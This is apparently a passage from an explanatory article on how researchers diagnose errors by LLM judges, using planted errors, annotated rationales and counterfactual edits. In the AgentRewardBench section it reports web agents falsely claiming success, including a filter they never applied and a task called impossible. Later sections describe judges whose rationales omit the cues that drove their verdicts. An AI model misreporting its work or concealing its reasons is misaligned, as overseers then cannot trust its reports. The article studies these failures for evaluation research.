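Three other judges also missed more factual errors than reasoning errors when they graded without a reference. This doesn't necessarily mean that they lacked knowledge more than deliberation. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's factual misses probably didn't come from facts it had never learned, because it had written the original answers and so had already stated many of the facts whose altered versions it later missed.

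The two groups also come from different prompts, so they are not matched pairs. The labels describe what each error is about rather than what a judge needs to catch it. For example, one of the "reasoning" errors replaces πr² with 2πr, which a judge can catch only if it knows or can derive the formula for a circle's area.

Having the judge write an explanation reduced missed factual errors by 13 points and slightly increased missed reasoning errors, the reverse of what one might expect if writing an explanation counts as a little extra thinking. It also made the judge change its score for harmless rewrites more often, in 29% of cases instead of 17%, so much of the apparent gain on facts may just come from less stable scores.

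The last column has a similar problem. With a reference, Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, so the 1% alone doesn't show that it detected the errors. Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score for it, so a score that misses an error doesn't always mean the judge failed to notice it.

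### Newer judges and longer work

Judges have improved since 2024, but researchers now give them harder material. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information and write long reports. A language model changed one step of the agent's work or one passage of its report, and two annotators checked that the change introduced the intended error and no other major one.

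The best judges caught 45.7% of the errors in reasoning, 54.5% of the errors in using tools such as search, and 47.5% of the errors in the final report. These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 ones. A judge had to give the original a strictly higher score to catch an error, so one that gave both versions four out of five would count as missing it. The figures therefore don't mean that the judges were guessing. Qwen3-32B caught none of the reasoning errors by this measure.

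The judges differed in which type of error they caught more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 45.7% of reasoning errors and 27.3% of tool errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 19.3% of reasoning errors and 53.0% of tool errors. If one type were just harder to catch, both judges should do worse on it, so the reversal suggests that the two types demand different abilities. Neither type isolates missing knowledge, but an experimenter with matched pairs could look for the same pattern, with one judge better at catching false facts and another better at catching invalid steps.

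The judges could also have caught many of the errors they missed. When they graded individual steps instead of the agent's whole record, GPT-5.4's detection of reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. The judges received no new facts, though they also had less text to search. Asking them to reason step by step had mixed effects, helping mainly when strong judges graded finished reports against a rubric.

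### A derivation without its rule

Logic puzzles can better isolate errors caused by too little deliberation, because a puzzle can state everything the judge needs to know. For *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 puzzles by working backward from a conclusion to its premises. They used Prover9, a program that checks whether a statement follows from others, to confirm that each puzzle worked. Language models then wrote derivations, and other models judged them.

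One puzzle includes this rule:

Rule 5: Operational and Dispensers → Controlled

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing Rule 5, which the conclusion requires. Prover9 rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. Another model's derivation did cite Rule 5, and every method correctly accepted it. The two derivations form a natural matched pair, though nobody planted QwQ's omission. Wu and colleagues describe only this one case and don't report how often judges miss such omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests that the problem is common. Six models that read both images and text had more trouble detecting omissions than any other type of planted reasoning error, and so did people.

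The prompt contains all the rules of this puzzle, so a judge needs only ordinary language and elementary logic, and its errors can't come from lacking a fact about the world. In another of Wu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human annotators on 77.3% of steps without thinking and on 87.2% with thinking. Thinking therefore reduced the number of disagreements by more than two-fifths without adding any facts.

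When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp only translated each step into formal notation and Prover9 decided whether the step was valid, agreement rose to 98.8%. The model could evidently read the steps well enough, so most of its errors as a judge must have come from checking them. However, the annotators were four of the paper's own authors.

The judges may also have passed the step that omitted Rule 5 out of leniency. The rule was in the prompt, so the conclusion was true in the puzzle, and a judge might treat the omission as acceptable shorthand. That would be a difference in standards, which more thinking wouldn't necessarily correct.

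An experimenter could test for leniency in two ways:

- Tell the judge that each step must follow from the cited premises alone. A lenient judge should now reject the step.
- Delete Rule 5 from the prompt as well. A lenient judge no longer has a rule to fill the gap with, so it should reject the step, while a careless judge may still pass it.

### False sentences in the answerer's reasoning

Many models now write pages of reasoning before an answer, and a judge may see that reasoning too. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) planted errors in such reasoning for *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B answered the questions and produced the reasoning. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own and only reported whether they were certain that the answer was correct.

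Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They made more and more of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge passed. Only 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
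|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.0 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Answer and original reasoning | 91.0 | 87.4 | 97.2 | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| Four true sentences added | 61.0 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| One of the four false | 58.8 | 55.0 | 95.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Two false | 51.4 | 51.4 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Three false | 52.2 | 52.2 | 87.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| All four false | 47.6 | 53.2 | 95.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

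For every judge except Llama, adding true sentences accounted for most of the drop in pass rate. GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 30 points when all the added sentences were true, and by another 5 when one was false. Without the true sentences as a control, an experimenter would have concluded that the judges were catching false facts, when they were mostly reacting to irrelevant text.

Adding more false sentences had no consistent effect, and GPT-4o passed more answers when all four sentences were false than when three were. The printed texts for those two conditions seem to be swapped, but GPT-4o's pass rate would still go up and down if the last two rows were switched.

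The experiment also can't show that a judge lacked knowledge, because these judges surely know how long a year is. The length of a year doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so when DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate reached zero, it was rejecting every correct answer along with the wrong ones.

The position of the added text mattered too. When the four true sentences came at the end of the reasoning, GPT-4o passed 39.2% of the answers instead of 18.4%. In a matched pair, the false fact and the invalid step should therefore appear at similar points in the answer.

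### Facts that no model can have learned

An experimenter can only estimate whether a judge knows a real fact, but can be sure that it hasn't learned an invented one. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) created two collections of documents with the same structure. One describes real people and places, and the other gives them invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. A question about the person Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after has a counterpart about the fictional Derek Veylan. Both questions take the same steps to answer, but a model can have already learned the facts only for the real one.

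Gu and colleagues call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is performance on the real version and P_S is performance on the invented one. Access to the documents narrowed the gap between the two but didn't close it, so familiar names seem to help a model even when it can look up the facts.

The method would also work for judges, although these experiments only tested models that answered questions or navigated between pages. An experimenter could invent a country whose accounting code treats leases of up to 20 months as short-term, then ask a judge to grade answers about that code. Without the rule, the judge can only guess. If it still makes errors after receiving the rule, those errors must have another cause.

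An error on invented material isn't necessarily caused by too little deliberation. Gu and colleagues point out that the reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge it usually relies on. To tell which, the experimenter needs to compare results on a parallel version that uses real material. The invented rule also shouldn't be one the judge is likely to ignore, since the judges Lee and colleagues tested often ignored references that contradicted their beliefs.

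### Planted errors stand out more than natural ones

A model that makes a natural error usually builds the rest of its answer around it, whereas a planted error often sits in text that otherwise points to the right answer. In Tu and colleagues' results, reasoning with natural errors made wrong answers more convincing. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when it graded them without seeing the reasoning, and about 87% when it saw the original reasoning. The planted sentences instead made judges reject more answers of every kind.

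Models can also plant errors badly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a model that often announced that it was making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible. A judge could catch such errors without much knowledge or deliberation.

A judge may be able to catch a planted false fact by reasoning, even if the fact is well written. If an answer says that a company opened in 1887 and hired its first programmers a year later, a judge can spot the error without knowing that the real date was 1987. To prevent this, the experimenter has to change every detail that depends on the false fact, or choose a false fact that nothing else in the answer contradicts. Conversely, when the planted error is an invalid step, a judge that already knows the right conclusion can reject the wrong one without checking the logic. Using invented names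 makes this less likely, because the judge has no prior knowledge of them to rely on.

Tests with planted false facts probably also underestimate how often missing knowledge causes false acceptances. When a candidate makes a factual error of its own, the judge may well lack the same fact, since models share many errors. A planted error usually replaces a fact that some model stated correctly, so the judge is less likely to lack it.

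### Correct answers that judges reject

A planted error can test whether a judge accepts a wrong answer, but not whether it rejects a correct one, such as the lease expense of $7,875. If an experiment included only flawed answers, a habit of rejecting correct ones would go undetected and could even raise the judge's score.

The usual remedy is to alter some answers without making them wrong. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests for judges, includes changes that should reverse the verdict and changes in wording, format or length that should not. *Variation in Verification* also measures how often a model recognizes correct solutions as well as incorrect ones. These controls measure how often a judge rejects good answers, but they don't identify the reason it does so.

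To find out why an AI judge errs, an experimenter could make correct answers harder to grade in two ways. One version would rely on a true but obscure fact, and the other on a valid step that combines several inferences. Wu and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. A derivation had established that at least one of two conditions held and that either would rule out infection. It then concluded in one step that there was no infection. The theorem prover Prover9 confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as the judge, rejected it even though the prompt contained everything needed to check it.

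## Do the judge's written reasons show why it erred?

When researchers plant an error, they know in advance what a judge needs to catch it. When a judge errs on its own, they can look for the cause in its rationale, the reasons it writes before or with its verdict. For example, a judge that fails the $7,875 answer and writes that IFRS 16 exempts only leases of up to twelve months seems to be missing knowledge. But a rationale can leave out whatever actually produced the verdict, so researchers need a way to check the cause they infer from it.

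### Labeling the first faulty statement

Annotating rationales takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of wrong verdicts, with both false acceptances and false rejections.
2. Read each rationale from the start and mark the first statement that is false, doesn't follow from what came before, or breaks the grading instructions.
3. Label that statement.
4. Have a second person label the same rationales independently, and calculate kappa between the two sets of labels.

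The first faulty statement matters most because later ones often follow from it. A judge that doesn't know about the low-value exemption may go on to calculate a present value without any further mistake.

| Label | What the rationale might contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "IFRS 16 exempts only leases of up to twelve months" | Fails $7,875 |
| Missing fact | A present value calculation, with no mention of any exemption | Fails $7,875 |
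| Faulty inference | "The rental is $10,500 a year and the lease ran for nine months of 2023, so the expense is $10,500" | Passes $10,500 |
| Missed detail | "The lease ran throughout 2023" | Passes $10,500 |
| Misapplied standard | "The accrual is wrong but the expense is right, so the answer passes," when the rule is to fail any answer with a mistake | Passes $7,875 with a wrong accrual |

A missing fact is the hardest to label because the annotator has to notice that something is absent rather than mark a false statement. A judge with room for only two sentences may also leave out a fact it knows.

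Annotators should also read some rationales for correct verdicts. If those contain as many factual errors as the rationales for wrong verdicts, the factual errors probably don't explain why the judge went wrong. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models that match patients to clinical trials, similarly points out that a right prediction with a wrong explanation goes unnoticed unless someone also checks the explanations of right predictions.

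### Judges that believed an agent's own account

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) studied 12 AI judges of web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. Six experts reviewed 1,302 records of agents at work, and the judges then decided whether each agent had succeeded. For every judge, at most 70% of the attempts it accepted had really succeeded.

Lù and colleagues read the failures of a GPT-4o judge to see why it erred, and described four common types. They give one example of each but no counts, so the paper doesn't show how often each type occurs.

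- **Misreading the screen.** A user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge, which had no screenshots, believed it.
- **Misleading reasoning.** An agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it. The judge repeated the claim.
- **Missed instructions.** A user asked an agent to buy a certain box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, and the judge accepted this as a purchase.
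- **Misused actions.** An agent found the driving time a user had asked for, but reported that the task was impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and overlooked the false report.

In the first example the judge lacked a fact, but the fact was about one web page, so training could not have taught it. The third example shows how much a label depends on the annotator. Lù and colleagues say the agent missed a detail of the instructions. But the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, so the judge had apparently registered the instruction to buy and misread what the agent did. Another annotator could reasonably label that a false fact.

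### Judges that name a mistake and still award the marks

Some written reasons show that a judge found the mistake in an answer but still gave the wrong mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. The judges had the reference solution and its marking scheme, so missing knowledge probably explains few of their errors. Even the best judge was at least two marks off on 26.3% of the answers. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks never differed by two or more.

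Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off on 64 answers. A language model proposed a reason for each disagreement, and experts corrected its labels.

| Label | What it covers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error severity | The judge penalized a mistake less than the examiner did | 26 (40.6%) |
| Logical rigor | The judge let a gap in the argument pass | 20 (31.3%) |
| Process norms | The judge gave credit despite missing steps or unusual presentation | 18 (28.1%) |

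Mao and colleagues publish excerpts from four cases, and in two of them Gemini named the student's key mistake. In one, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini called this a major error, then gave credit for later work on the wrong function and awarded 11 marks out of 14. The examiner awarded 2. In the other, the student had to show that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms, and also left the first term out of a sum. Gemini mentioned both mistakes and awarded 10 marks, compared with the examiner's 5.

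The judge made these two errors because it applied a more lenient standard than the examiner, not because it lacked knowledge or failed to notice the mistake. Its prompt included an instruction to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better, which may have encouraged this leniency. That could explain some of the "process norms" cases in particular.

Nearly all the available labels describe differences in strictness, so the counts don't show that leniency causes most of Gemini's errors. The model that proposed the labels was told to choose "other" only if the disagreement was not about strictness. With no label for a missing fact or an overlooked step, annotators are unlikely to report either. The label "logical rigor" covers both gaps that the judge overlooked and gaps that it noticed but barely penalized, such as the unproven geometric sequence. The 20 cases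 with this label could therefore include many overlooked gaps or hardly any.

### A missing fact and a faulty inference can be the same error

Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers often treat "lack of knowledge" and "incorrect reasoning" as independent types of error, even though the first often leads to the second. A judge that lacks knowledge of the low-value exemption will conclude that Abigail must record a right-of-use asset. One annotator might label this error as lack of knowledge, and another as incorrect reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues propose sorting errors by where they occur: in extracting information, in reasoning, or in a mismatch between the explanation and the prediction. But their scheme counts lack of knowledge as a reasoning error, so it reduces the overlap by dropping the distinction needed here, between missing knowledge and faulty reasoning.

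In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) labeled errors in a model's premises separately from errors in its conclusion. They divided wrong conclusions into those drawn from false premises and those drawn from incomplete ones. The models were answering 175 questions on American civil procedure, not acting as judges, but the same method would work on a judge's rationale.

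Mishra and colleagues have no separate label for a wrong conclusion from correct premises. They argue that such a conclusion comes from incomplete premises, because either a premise is missing or the model did not write it down. By that argument, any faulty inference could count as a missing fact. Suppose a judge writes that the limit for a short-term lease is 12 months, that the van lease lasts 15 months, and that the lease is therefore short-term. An annotator could say that the missing premise is "15 is more than 12," but nobody would conclude that the judge didn't know this.

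Human annotators checked 120 chains of reasoning, 30 from each of four models. They found 59 wrong conclusions from false premises and 11 from incomplete premises. The labels can't show how many of those 11 came from ignorance and how many from a bad inference.

The labels for premises have a similar problem. Of the 131 labels annotators gave to faulty premises, 115 were "misinterpretation." This category covers at least three different causes: misunderstanding a rule, leaving out part of the given facts, and applying a rule incorrectly. The prompt supplied the relevant law, so probably few of these errors occurred because a model had never learned a rule. But a model may have held a false belief about what a legal term means.

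In one question, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay. Under the rules, she counts as living there "indefinitely" because she has no definite plan to leave. One model wrote that her intentions were somewhat ambiguous, then correctly concluded that her legal home was in Colorado. An automatic annotator labeled the remark about ambiguity a misinterpretation, although Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they explain the right answer.

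### How well annotators agree

Three people separately labeled ten of the chains, and the average kappa between them was 0.82. That is high, but all ten chains came from one small model, and annotators agree more easily when one broad category covers most errors. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels identify the right cause. The annotators read the same rationales, so a rationale that misrepresents why the model erred will mislead all of them in the same way.

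Annotation is slow as well. Each chain took 30 to 60 minutes, so Mishra and colleagues built an automatic annotator from GPT-4o. It often confused misinterpretations with invented facts or irrelevant premises, so they had it explain each error as well as label it. They then compared its results with the human annotations on the same 120 chains:

- It found 115 of 132 faulty steps, or 87%. The figure for individual models ranged from 84% to 91%.
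- It recognized 361 of 405 sound steps, or 89%.

Sound steps were about three times as common as faulty ones, so even with this fairly low false alarm rate, 44 of the 159 steps that the annotator flagged (28%) were sound. Gemini 1.5 Flash, used in place of GPT-4o, correctly labeled only about 21% of the sound steps in one model's chains. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may do better, but a researcher would need to check a new annotator against people in the same way.

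False alarms matter even more when estimating how often models reach right answers by faulty reasoning. The human annotators found false premises behind 9 of 48 correct conclusions. The automatic annotator flagged errors behind about 40% of GPT-4o's correct answers. But if the annotator wrongly flags 11% of sound steps, and these false alarms are independent, it would flag nearly half of all error-free reasoning chains of GPT-4o's average length. The 40% could therefore be mostly false alarms.

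### Reasons that leave out the cause

Even perfect annotation shows only what is wrong with the rationale. It can't show that the faulty statement caused the wrong verdict.

A judge sometimes writes its rationale after its verdict, so the rationale can't have produced the verdict. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health. Ten dietitians compared the same diet answers, and ten psychologists compared the same mental health answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

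In their explanations, the experts often pointed out inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 did not mention. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could not recognize the harm. But they asked it for an explanation only after it had stated its preference, and for just two or three sentences. GPT-4 could have recognized the harm without mentioning it. Asking it directly whether the advice was harmful would have been a better test of its knowledge.

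A second kind of experiment gives the judge a reason for its verdict that it ought to ignore, then checks whether the rationale mentions it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the irrelevant cue was a label stating who had written an answer or when. The experiment has two measures:

- verdict shift rate = share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap labels
- cue acknowledgment rate = share of rationales that mention the label as a reason

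Judges consistently favored answers labeled 2025 over those labeled 1950. They also preferred answers labeled as human to those labeled as a language model's, and preferred either kind to answers of unknown origin. None of the rationales acknowledged the labels. An annotator who read them would have had to attribute the verdicts to something else, perhaps a false fact or missed detail that had not influenced the judge.

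The second measure, the acknowledgment rate, can mislead because a rationale that doesn't mention the label is accurate if the label didn't affect the verdict. In one comparison in *The Silent Judge*, swapping the human and language model labels produced a shift of only 4%, so for most of those verdicts there was no influence to report. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate only for verdicts that changed. This restriction doesn't affect a rate of zero, but it could change the rate when some rationales mention the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures with 100 judgments per dataset and cue. A 4% shift in 100 judgments would be four verdicts, which could be due to chance.

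*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful reasons rationalization bias. It describes an explanation as faithful if it reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the verdict, and expresses part of this idea as an equation:

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

Here *r* is the judge's ranking of several summaries, *X* is the set of features that determined it, and *e* is the explanation. Once *X* is known, the explanation should add no information about the ranking. This condition isn't enough, since a judge that always wrote "the first summary is clearer" would satisfy it.

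The features that determined a ranking are also hard to observe, so *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a more practical test. The experimenter keeps the texts the same, changes an irrelevant cue, and checks that neither the verdict nor measurable properties of the explanation change. A judge can pass this test and still misreport an error caused by missing knowledge, because the test covers only the cues the experimenter thought to change.

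Rationales are still useful, though what they contain is better evidence than what they leave out. If a judge correctly states the low-value exemption and then rejects the $7,875 answer, it did not lack that fact. If it never mentions the exemption, it may not know the rule, may not have recalled it, or may have had it in mind without writing it down.

### Editing the rationale to test a label

A researcher can test whether a faulty statement influenced the verdict by correcting it. Suppose a judge writes "The lease ran throughout 2023" and goes on to pass the $10,500 answer. The test has four steps:

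1. Cut the rationale off just after that sentence.
2. Replace the sentence with "The lease ran from 1 April 2023."
3. Let the judge continue from there to a verdict, at least ten times.
4. Do the same with the original sentence in place, and again with a harmless change to some other sentence.

The runs with the original sentence show how often the judge would have corrected itself anyway, and the runs with a harmless change show whether any edit makes it more careful. If the judge rejects the answer in nine of ten runs with the correction and in one of ten under each of the other conditions, the sentence evidently mattered. If the correction makes no difference, the label probably names the wrong cause, or only one of several.

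The test shows whether a statement influenced the verdict, but not why the judge wrote that statement. To tell missing knowledge from too little deliberation, the researcher still has to ask the judge about the relevant facts separately or give it more time to deliberate.

The method also requires a judge that reasons before giving its verdict and can continue from altered text. Developers of closed models may not allow users to edit the reasoning.

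### Do the labels predict what helps?

A more direct test compares the labels with the remedies. Annotators first label a set of errors, and the researcher then gives the judge the relevant facts or a larger thinking budget. In this invented example, there are 100 errors:

| Label | Errors | Corrected by facts | Corrected by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing fact | 40 | 30 (75%) | 8 (20%) |
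| Faulty inference or missed detail | 60 | 12 (20%) | 39 (65%) |

Labels like these would be useful because they predict fairly well which remedy will work. If facts had instead corrected 42% of the errors in each row, the total would be the same, but the labels would not help predict the remedy, however well the annotators agreed. The annotators have to finish before anyone sees the results, and a plain rerun is again needed to measure how many errors would have disappeared by chance.

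The two studies of judges include rough checks of this kind, but they compare only totals. If judges often err because they can't see the screen, a screenshot should help. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a text description of the final web page, with or without a screenshot of it. With the screenshot, the share of its acceptances that were right rose only from 61.5% to 62.1%, and the share of successful attempts that it accepted fell from 86.1% to 81.7%. The label could still be right, because the final page may not contain the missing fact. A product's own page, for example, doesn't show which row of the list it came from. Misreading the screen may also have caused few of the errors.

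Mao and colleagues attribute Gemini's errors to the wrong standard of strictness. If they are right, more checking should do little to reduce the errors. When the prompt told Gemini to verify every step before marking, the share of answers on which it was at least two marks off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Examples of the examiner's marking should help more, because they show how the standard is applied. But when Gemini saw one strong and one weak answer to the same problem with the examiner's marks, the share fell only to 26.0%, and for Qwen 3.5 Plus it rose from 26.3% to 27.5%. Two examples may be too few to convey a standard, or some of the errors labeled as leniency may have had another cause.
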